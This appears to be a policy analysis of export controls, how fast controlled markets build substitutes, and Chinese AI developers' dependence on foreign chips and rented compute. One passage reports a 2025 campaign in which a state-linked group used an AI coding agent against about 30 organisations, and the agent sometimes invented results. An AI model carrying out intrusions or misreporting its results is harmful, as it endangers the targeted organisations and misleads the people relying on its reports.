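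The second measure did take effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Officials reportedly acted because of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had said that a preview of its most advanced model found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order covered even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

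Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July, so that interruption lasted a month at most. It probably did little immediate harm to allied security, since most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But the United States gained no concession from its allies through the order, because it asked them for none. The allies learned that they could lose access through no fault of their own, and in Clayton and colleagues' model, that expectation leads countries to protect themselves.

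Five months is hardly long enough to build a large data centre or train a rival model, and most of the computers allied governments have in place predate the order. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany, opened in September 2025. In February 2025, a month after the diffusion rule, the European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for much larger AI centres. Such machines would protect Europeans if an American company switched off a service, but they offer less protection against a ban on chip sales, since JUPITER, for example, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

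Governments also need a model to run on these computers, and few can afford to train one that matches the leaders. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. At that rate, training one in three years would cost 8 to 43 times as much as it does today. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to pool their resources, negotiate guarantees of access and run existing models in data centres they control.

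The easiest substitutes to get are models with downloadable weights, and many of the best are Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3. British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control through a known browser flaw, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
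| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Completed the whole attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have found the gap smaller. The tests also measured attacking skills, and a defender may need different ones. Even so, an ally that lost the American models in July would have had a usable substitute that was clearly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Adopting it would make the ally less dependent on Washington and somewhat more dependent on China. Nobody can take back weights that a government has already downloaded, but Moonshot or the Chinese authorities could withhold the next version.

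## How fast controlled markets build substitutes

Buyers who lose access to a technology usually find some substitute within a few years. Matching the original takes much longer. Substitutes for controlled satellites, encryption and chipmaking tools have not yet gained most of the world market. The table shows the years from the start of each control, up to December 2026 for the chip tools.

| Controlled product | Control began | First substitute | Parity | Market replacement |
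|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites with American parts | 1999 | 3 years to go on sale, 6 to fly | not reached in 15 years | not reached in 15 years |
| Strong encryption in mass-market software | 1992 | about 3 years or less | 7 years or less, in specialist products only | not reached in 8 years |
| Etching tools | 2022 | already on sale | not yet, after 4 years | not yet |
| Deposition tools | 2022 | already on sale | not yet, after 4 years | not yet |
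| Polishing tools | 2022 | already on sale | not yet, after 4 years | not yet |
| Immersion DUV machines | 2023 | about 3 years, if the first Chinese machines work | not yet | not yet |
| EUV machines | 2019 | not yet, after 7 years | not yet | not yet |

The United States relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 and most of its satellite rules in 2014, so nobody knows how long full replacement would have taken. The satellite row also overstates substitution, because Alcatel's "ITAR-free" model turned out to contain controlled parts. China's satellite market is an exception to the last column, since the American ban immediately sent every Chinese order to other suppliers.

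How fast a controlled market appears to build substitutes depends heavily on the starting date. According to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), the etching company AMEC dates from 2004 and hopes to join the first tier of global suppliers by 2035. Hwatsing, which makes polishing tools, grew out of university research that CSET traces to 2000. It reached about a tenth of the world market in 2023, one year after the American rule but 23 years after the research began.

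### Supercomputers

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer. The United States feared the machine could help design weapons and would approve only a less powerful model, for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a research centre, C-DAC, in 1988 and gave it three years to build an alternative. C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It linked 64 processors from the British company Inmos, so India had replaced the American machine with help from another foreign supplier. Scientists had to rewrite their programs to run on many small processors at once. India has kept building PARAM machines, but its leading science institute installed a Cray in 2015, and its weather researchers installed another in 2018.

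China seems to have responded much faster to a similar refusal. In 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List and refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, topped the TOP500, the standard ranking. It used Chinese-designed processors and ran almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the ranking's test.

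Fourteen months was too short to design TaihuLight's processor and build a computer with 40,960 of them. Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway line of processors for about a decade, and an earlier version powered a supercomputer in 2011. TaihuLight also belonged to a centre in Wuxi that the 2015 ban did not cover. Tianhe-2, whose upgrade the ban had blocked, got Chinese accelerator chips only around 2018 and kept its old Intel processors. Three years is therefore a better estimate of how long it took to produce a substitute after the ban.

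TaihuLight did not replace Intel in the wider market either. Intel supplied the processors for about nine in ten systems on the June 2016 list, so at least 120 of China's 167 systems must have used them. A government can pay for one record-breaking machine long before ordinary customers have a reason to switch. TaihuLight also scored lower than Tianhe-2 on another benchmark that depends more on moving data in and out of memory.

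### Satellite navigation

The United States lets anyone use GPS without charge, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it can still deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. (GLONASS is the weakest example, because the Soviet Union started it as a military rival to GPS.)

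European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, and the system began service in December 2016. China started BeiDou in 1994, and it began covering the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020. The basic method was public, but each system needed a fleet of satellites with atomic clocks and a network of ground stations.

GPS has kept its users because modern phones combine signals from several systems. Yet the United States has lost most of the leverage it had over Europe and China, because their receivers would keep working without GPS. Market share would not show this change. The case also supports Clayton and colleagues' claim that fear of a cut-off is enough to start substitution, although armed forces have their own reasons to want a navigation system that no foreign government controls.

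### Rare earths and chip chemicals

Japan bought about 90 percent of its rare earths from China in 2010, when a dispute over a fishing boat interrupted supplies. The Japanese government and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner, which began processing in Malaysia within about three years. Japan's dependence on China fell to about 60 percent over the following decade.

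That reduction did not solve the hardest part of the problem, which was the supply of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, needed for magnets that work at high temperatures. Lynas first produced separated dysprosium in May 2025, a month after China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within about two months of the new requirement, Ford and Suzuki had stopped some production for lack of parts, so China still had leverage 15 years after it gave its customers a clear warning.

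Part of the reason is that China let the pressure ease. Prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, an American company that had reopened a large mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015.

South Korea had more success replacing one controlled chemical. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. One was hydrogen fluoride, which is used for etching and cleaning. Korean companies were producing high-purity versions within about a year. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to about 8 percent in 2022.

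Japan's share of South Korea's imported photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, fell much less over the same period, from about 93 percent to 77 percent. Some of the new supply came from a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese company. Hydrogen fluoride was probably easier to replace largely because more than half of South Korea's imports already came from outside Japan, while few companies outside Japan could make advanced photoresist. Japan also kept approving some sales until it ended the restrictions in 2023, so Korean factories could test alternatives without stopping production.

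### Projecting the Chinese share of chip tools

Chinese tools rose from 25 percent of the machines installed in Chinese factories in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes these figures to an industry association, while Lee Hyung-doo credits the research firm Jiwei. One way to project them is with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that forecasters often use for the spread of a new product. It rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again when only reluctant customers remain. On such a curve the odds grow by the same factor every year, where

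odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

A share of 25 percent gives odds of 0.333, and 35 percent gives 0.538, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.6. At a share of 90 percent the odds are 9. The time needed to get there is

ln(9 ÷ 0.538) ÷ ln(1.615) ≈ 5.9 years

The Chinese share would pass 50 percent in 2027 and 90 percent in 2031. But any two points fit a logistic curve perfectly, so they cannot show whether the market is following one. The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the two figures. If the true figures were 27 and 33 percent, reaching 90 percent would take about ten years, and if they were 23 and 37 percent, about four.

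Other measures give different starting points. TrendForce has also reported a self-sufficiency rate of 13.6 percent for 2024, and Caixin (2025) put domestic equipment at 21 percent of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2025, with up to 40 percent in new production lines. The Japanese research firm MIR has a longer series that measures spending instead of machines, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). The table applies the same calculation to both sets of figures.

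| Measure of the Chinese share | Change | Yearly growth in odds | Years from 2025 to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, by number of machines | 25% to 35%, 2024–2025 | × 1.62 | 6 |
| Tools for making chips, by spending | 10% to 21%, 2021–2025 | × 1.24 | 16 |
| Etching tools only, by spending | 10% to 37%, 2021–2025 | × 1.52 | 7 |
| Cleaning tools only, by spending | 23% to 30%, 2021–2025 | × 1.09 | 34 |

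The 2059 projection for cleaning tools is not credible, since they are among the easier tools. The row shows how much a projection can depend on a few years of data.

Toolmakers' accounts offer a rough check on the two curves. On the faster curve, the share of machines would reach about 46.5 percent in 2026. The Chinese equipment market grew by 7 percent in the first quarter, according to ifeng. If it grew at that rate all year and prices did not change, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have to rise by about 42 percent to reach that share. The slower curve for spending would require a rise of about 27 percent. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of the ten listed companies increased revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of the year. That range fits the slower curve better, though a full test would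 need each company's size and its sales outside China.

Hsiao also found that profit margins mostly did not rise with revenue, so some of the growth may depend on low prices or official support. TrendForce reports an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Such a rule can quickly raise Chinese suppliers' market share, but it makes that share a poorer guide to the quality of their tools.

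Falling foreign sales are not clear evidence of substitution either. Japan's five largest toolmakers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, while the Chinese market stayed about the same size in 2025, which suggests substitution. But China's share of ASML's sales also fell eight percentage points, to 19 percent, in early 2026, according to 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), even though ASML had almost no Chinese competition. An end to stockpiling and stronger demand elsewhere could explain much of that fall.

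### The lithography ceiling and the moving frontier

Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chip tools. If Chinese firms replaced every other kind of tool but sold no lithography machines, they would capture just over three quarters of the spending. A curve that reaches 90 percent of spending therefore depends on Chinese firms making lithography machines too. Their share of the number of machines could pass 90 percent without lithography, but an advanced factory would still depend on ASML.

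*On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) models how technologies replace one another. It finds that when some technologies approach a limit on their share, the market can split into groups, with substitution continuing only within each group. Chinese etching tools can likewise keep displacing American ones without bringing China any closer to an EUV machine.

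A TrendForce figure suggests that lithography is further along, with a domestic substitution rate of 18 percent, up about six points from 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.2 percent of world sales that Dohmen and Feldgoise report for Chinese lithography companies. If Chinese factories bought a third of the world's lithography tools, those sales would be only 0.6 percent of the Chinese market. The 18 percent may measure the number of machines rather than their value, or include simpler equipment. TrendForce also mentions 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components by officially backed buyers in 2025. They were worth 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan (under $300,000) each. An immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

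The technology that Chinese firms need to match also keeps advancing. Naura now supplies more than 60 percent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, which use technology that leading foreign chipmakers introduced in about 2011. CSIS thinks the recent Chinese gains probably reflect sales of tools for making such older chips. A company could supply that whole market without making any tools suitable for the newest AI chips. The Chinese tools may also contain foreign parts. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst quoted by KrASIA, compares China's toolmakers to its C919 airliner, which Chinese workers assemble from American and European components.

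The best available guide to how fast China can build its own lithography machines may be how long ASML took. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) uses that history to predict commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. The next month, after news that a Shanghai company had begun producing immersion machines, ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) suggested that the forecast was already out of date. But the forecast concerns commercial scale, and five machines that still need testing are at most a first substitute. The 20 machines planned for 2027 would be stronger evidence against the forecast if chipmakers used them for volume production.

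Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's current EUV technology with ASML's in 2004. Chipmakers began using ASML's EUV machines for mass production in about 2019, 15 years later. At the same speed, China would reach mass production in about 2040. Chinese engineers could go faster because they know that the method works, and TrendForce (2025) reports that they built their prototype with parts from older ASML machines. Former ASML employees have reportedly helped. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would come well after even the later date.

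### Why past cases can mislead

The best-known cases of export controls make substitution look faster than it usually is. People remember Alcatel's satellites because they were advertised as ITAR-free, and TaihuLight because it topped a world ranking, but a customer who keeps buying the controlled product attracts no such attention. Governments also tend to control products that are hard to make, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction.

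Leaving out unfinished cases also makes substitution look faster than it is, because it removes the slowest cases. Suppose buyers replace three of five controlled products after 3, 5 and 7 years, and are still waiting for substitutes for the other two after 10. The finished cases average 5 years, but the average for all five must be at least 7 and could be far higher. Statistical methods originally developed for medical studies, where some patients are still alive at the end, can use the fact that a case has lasted at least 10 years without guessing when it will end.

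Those methods work well only if cases drop out for reasons unrelated to the outcome, but export control cases often drop out for related reasons. Washington lifted its control on etching machines in 2015 because a Chinese substitute existed. Governments may also relax a control when their own companies are losing customers. The main table contains no completed market replacement, so even a good method could give only a lower limit on how long replacement takes.

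Finally, nobody can observe the same market without the control. China might have had its own immersion machine in 2026 anyway, or in 2032. The table shows how long substitution took under a control, but the control's effect on leverage depends on how much longer substitution would have taken without it.

### What predicts the speed

How fast substitutes appear seems to depend mostly on whether people can copy the product. Programmers put strong encryption back into Netscape's browser in hours, while China needed decades to build a modern jet engine.

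Substitution is also faster when rival suppliers already exist. South Korea could replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly because other suppliers already made it, and India could use British processors. In such cases, a control mainly moves orders from one company to another. When the controller and its allies have the only suppliers, someone has to create a new one.

The number of hard steps has a stronger effect than it might seem. If a team has an 80 percent chance of solving each difficult part within five years, and the parts are independent, its chance of finishing the whole product in that time is

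0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of difficult parts

If each part independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all are ready is 33 percent for a product with five parts and 11 percent for one with ten. Extra money can raise the chance for each part, but the product still must wait for the slowest one. This may be why China's large budgets have produced good etching tools before a good lithography machine.

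A large home market helps a new supplier recover its costs and find faults in its products. China bought about 37 percent of the world's chip equipment in 2025, which gives its toolmakers far more customers than C-DAC had for supercomputers in India. State funding can partly make up for a lack of customers, as it did for Galileo. It seems to work best when it also pays for the years after the first product appears, while the substitute is still worse or more expensive than the original.

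A dozen cases are too few to separate these explanations, because they overlap so much. China combines a large market, generous subsidies and many engineers, and the hardest products also tend to have the fewest rivals. A formula that predicted the exact delay from these factors would be falsely precise.

### Rough ranges by type of good

The ranges below measure time from the start of a serious effort to build or find a substitute, which may come long before a control. Each range is a judgement based on a few cases, and the ranges for the goods hardest to replace include expected dates.

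| Type of good | First substitute | Parity | Most of the controlled market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with public methods | days to 3 years | up to 7 years | more than 8 years if customers prefer familiar products |
| Materials with several suppliers | under 2 years | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Materials that few companies can purify | 3 to 15 years | 5 to more than 15 years | more than 15 years |
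| Satellites and supercomputers | 3 to 10 years | 10 to more than 15 years | more than 15 years |
| Navigation networks | 14 to 18 years | 14 to 26 years | not needed to end the leverage |
| Etching, deposition and polishing tools | 5 to 10 years | 15 to 25 years | 20 to 30 years |
| Advanced lithography and jet engines | 20 to 35 years | more than 30 years | unknown |

A controller usually has less time than these numbers suggest, because the buyer has already started work on a substitute when the controls begin. China's national chip effort began in 2006, 20 years before its immersion machines entered production. If a usable EUV machine takes 25 to 33 years from the same date, it will arrive between 2031 and 2039, which is 12 to 20 years after the Dutch government stopped SMIC's order.

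### Whether AI shortens the wait

There seems to be no direct evidence yet that AI-assisted engineering has shortened the time needed to replace a controlled product. Better AI should help most with writing and checking software. It can also search through possible designs for a lens or a light source. But toolmakers still have to manufacture the parts, and chipmakers still need months of test runs.

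This limits the gain even from very capable systems. If design takes four years of a ten-year project and AI makes it five times faster, the project still takes 6.8 years. Saving more time would require AI to improve manufacturing and testing too, perhaps by using factory data to find the causes of faults. That is plausible, and forecasts based on ASML's history would then overestimate how long a substitute takes to build.

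The closest evidence concerns theft. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but few of the break-ins succeeded and it sometimes invented results. Hacking that takes less human work could give competitors more designs to copy. It would probably help least with the products that have taken longest to replace, since China spent decades on stealth fighters and jet engines even with stolen data.

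Company records could provide a better test of whether AI is speeding up substitution. If it is, the time between a tool's first prototype and a chipmaker's repeat order should fall for both controlled tools and similar tools that no government controls. If the time falls only for controlled tools, the more likely cause is customers' fear of losing their foreign suppliers.

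## How much AI developers in China still depend on controlled chips

Chinese AI developers can train models without a Chinese-built EUV machine. They can buy Chinese chips, keep using foreign chips they bought legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent time on foreign chips abroad. By the most detailed public estimate, foreign chips provided about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies in early 2026, and the companies rented more than half of that.

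### Where the computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute from each source separately. Because chips differ so much in speed, it converts them all into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip that can do half as many 8-bit calculations a second counts as half an H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
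| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is roughly 14 percent of the computing power of all AI chips sold by leading designers. A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from how much computing power China's AI industry would need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author says this involved a lot of guessing, so the close match may be partly luck.

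The legal purchases best approximate China's stockpile, since nearly all of these chips arrived before the United States restricted their type. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes Chinese companies buying more whenever they expected a new restriction. About 1.5 million of the legally purchased chips were H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Some chips burn out with use, and ChinaTalk's estimate does not subtract them.

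*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of smuggled chips higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used two methods. It collected allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The documented allegations come to almost 300,000, mostly from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had uncovered about a quarter of the trade. Nobody knows the real proportion, so its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

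Epoch AI also notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This premium is unusually direct evidence of American leverage, because some Chinese buyers will pay it for chips that come without Nvidia's support, even though they can buy Chinese chips legally.

The figure for rented chips is the least certain, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The delay in sending data over long distances probably does not stop developers from using these chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and it hardly matters if an engineer's command arrives a fraction of a second later. Chinese rules on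 sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### Chinese and American chips compared

Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best current chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

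A weak chip is not decisive by itself, because a developer can connect more of them:

total computing power = number of chips × performance per chip

Huawei, however, would have to make five to eight million chips to match a million of Nvidia's best, and it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute quotes an estimate that puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of the American total, which includes other American chip designers.

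Total chip output matters more than the specification of any one chip because a developer needs computing power to run experiments, train its next model and serve the users of its current one at the same time. A country that makes only tens of thousands of good chips can supply one impressive project, as China did with the TaihuLight supercomputer, and still leave most of its developers short. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

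Chipmaking tools that China cannot yet replace limit its output of AI chips, but Epoch AI considers memory the tighter constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. If Huawei could get no foreign memory, its output might fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, partly because Nvidia's output is growing fast. So even the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's table are not fully independent of foreign technology.

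Dependence on software is harder to measure. Gupta and colleagues found that the training code for a Tencent model used an Nvidia library for passing data between chips. The library works only with Nvidia hardware, so a developer moving to Huawei chips would have to replace it and test the result. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, in training a model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output from Western hardware.

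Since then, the Chinese delivery company Meituan has claimed that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are already a usable substitute for Nvidia's in training large models. They would still be much less capable, since Meituan would probably have needed far fewer Nvidia chips.

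### Who stopped the sales of Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Its share was 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Four other Chinese suppliers together had another 19 percent of the market.

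These shares are based on the number of chips, which is a poor guide to computing power. Huawei's 572,000 chips had roughly the computing power of 300,000 H100s. IDC does not say which Nvidia models it counted. If they were all H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's speed, Nvidia supplied about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a third as much as Huawei. If they were all B200s, a newer chip that American rules bar from China, the figure would be 1.7 million, more than five times as much as Huawei. The true mix probably lies somewhere in between, so market share alone cannot show which company supplied more computing power.

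Other estimates do not settle the matter. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Nvidia and its American rival AMD will together have only 10 percent of the market in 2026, as MPAK (2026) reports in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia*. If Nvidia had 34 percent in the first half, the market would have to be 2.4 times as large in the second half to bring the yearly share down to 10 percent, even with no further American sales. So TrendForce and IDC are probably counting different things. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, agrees that Chinese suppliers now have most of the home market, but finds that Nvidia still leads where developers train their most advanced models.

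Beijing is partly responsible for the fall in Nvidia's share. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it. It allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Chinese regulators later banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They also blocked the more powerful H200 after Washington permitted it in 2026. Chinese companies now need official approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

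Because Beijing has already refused the H200, Washington has little leverage through legal chip sales for now, although it could still offer something better. But the refusal does not mean that Chinese developers could do without foreign chips. The officials who decide on imports seem willing to accept slower AI development now in return for a stronger chip industry later, while the companies want computing power. Chinese companies have kept paying for Nvidia chips on the black market and in data centres abroad, where Beijing's import rules have less effect.

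### The rule on rented computing power

The American rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the largest of these sources by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, computing power is significant when the chips serving those companies have a combined score above 12 million. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A developer needs thousands of such chips to train a leading model.

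Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centres that are connected and share their work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule also applies when a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later rents them to a Chinese company. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears diversion, now need a licence whoever the customer is, though buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

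Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they keep serving those companies without one, they risk losing access to future chips. The US government is thus using its leverage over data centre owners, who need to keep buying from Nvidia, to restrict Chinese tenants that may have no dealings with an American company.

If Chinese companies lost all this rented computing power and nothing replaced it, their total would fall by about 36 percent on ChinaTalk's central estimate, or by between a quarter and a half across its range for rented chips. Smuggling would probably make up for some of the loss, since Epoch AI found that tighter controls had increased the incentive to smuggle in 2025.

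The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If every release takes the same amount of computing power, doubling the gap implies that Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power abroad.

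This is the best recent evidence that the United States still has leverage over Chinese developers through chips. But the sources are unnamed, and someone at Moonshot who wanted Washington to soften the rule, or Beijing to provide more Chinese chips, would have a reason to overstate the damage. The doubling is also a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, and American officials may grant some licences.

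The same report describes a delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, which planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The new rule is unlikely to have caused the delay, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centres still had almost three months to comply. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. That source expected the rule to cause further delay, possibly into 2027.

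The Business Times reports that data centre operators in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, fell by 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. One would expect such a fall if Chinese tenants were leaving, though a single price index could have moved for other reasons over a few weeks.

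### Whether better algorithms make the chips matter less

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta et al., 2024) argued that hardware controls were futile because better software could make up for worse chips. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20 chips. Tencent used a design called a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text, so the model can grow without a matching increase in calculations. It also stored numbers with less precision, which saves memory and time, and spread the model across many chips to make the most of each chip's memory. The paper concluded that such methods had eroded the American advantage.

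The H20 was an American chip that Tencent could buy legally. Hunyuan-Large therefore shows that Washington had set its limits too loosely, or in the wrong place, for that generation of models, but not that Tencent could have managed without Nvidia. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100, which helped Tencent fit a large model on its chips.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 after nearly four years of chip controls, looks like stronger evidence for the efficiency argument. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot says that its new design delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing power.

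But Moonshot may have used chips that the controls were meant to deny it. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), and Kratsios did not publish proof with his accusation. If he is right, K3 shows that the controls leaked, and is much weaker evidence about whether a developer can succeed without controlled chips. Moonshot's reported fear of losing its overseas data centres fits that reading.

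K3's price is another small sign that efficiency gains have not ended the chip shortage. It launched at about $12 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models and far above Moonshot's earlier prices, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Larger models also cost more to run, so chip scarcity may not fully explain the price.

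A general reply to the efficiency argument is that a better algorithm also helps whoever has the most chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer has 10 units of computing power and a Chinese developer has 1. If both adopt a method that makes each unit 2.5 times as productive, they can do 25 and 2.5 units of work. The ratio is still ten to one, but the absolute gap has grown from 9 to 22.5.

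This reply works only if both sides learn the method. Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and some of its software for running models, so American companies can study and copy much of what it did. American companies tend to keep their methods secret. As long as they do, Chinese advances in efficiency will spread to the United States more easily than American ones spread to China, although some American knowledge still reaches China through distillation and departing employees.

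The reply also doesn't hold for every purpose of a control. Shared efficiency gains don't change the ratio between the two sides, which is what matters if the aim is to keep a lead. But they steadily defeat a control meant to stop a developer from reaching some fixed level, such as the ability to find serious software flaws. In the example, a task that needs 5 units of work is out of the Chinese developer's reach only until two such improvements raise its capacity to 6.25, regardless of its American rival's greater capacity.

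Leverage depends on whether Chinese developers want a fixed level of AI capability or are trying to keep up with the most advanced models as they improve. Developers with a fixed target will need foreign chips less as their methods improve. Those trying to keep up can use every chip they get, and better methods may even make extra chips more valuable to them. Chinese developers continue to rent foreign chips, which suggests that most are trying to keep up.

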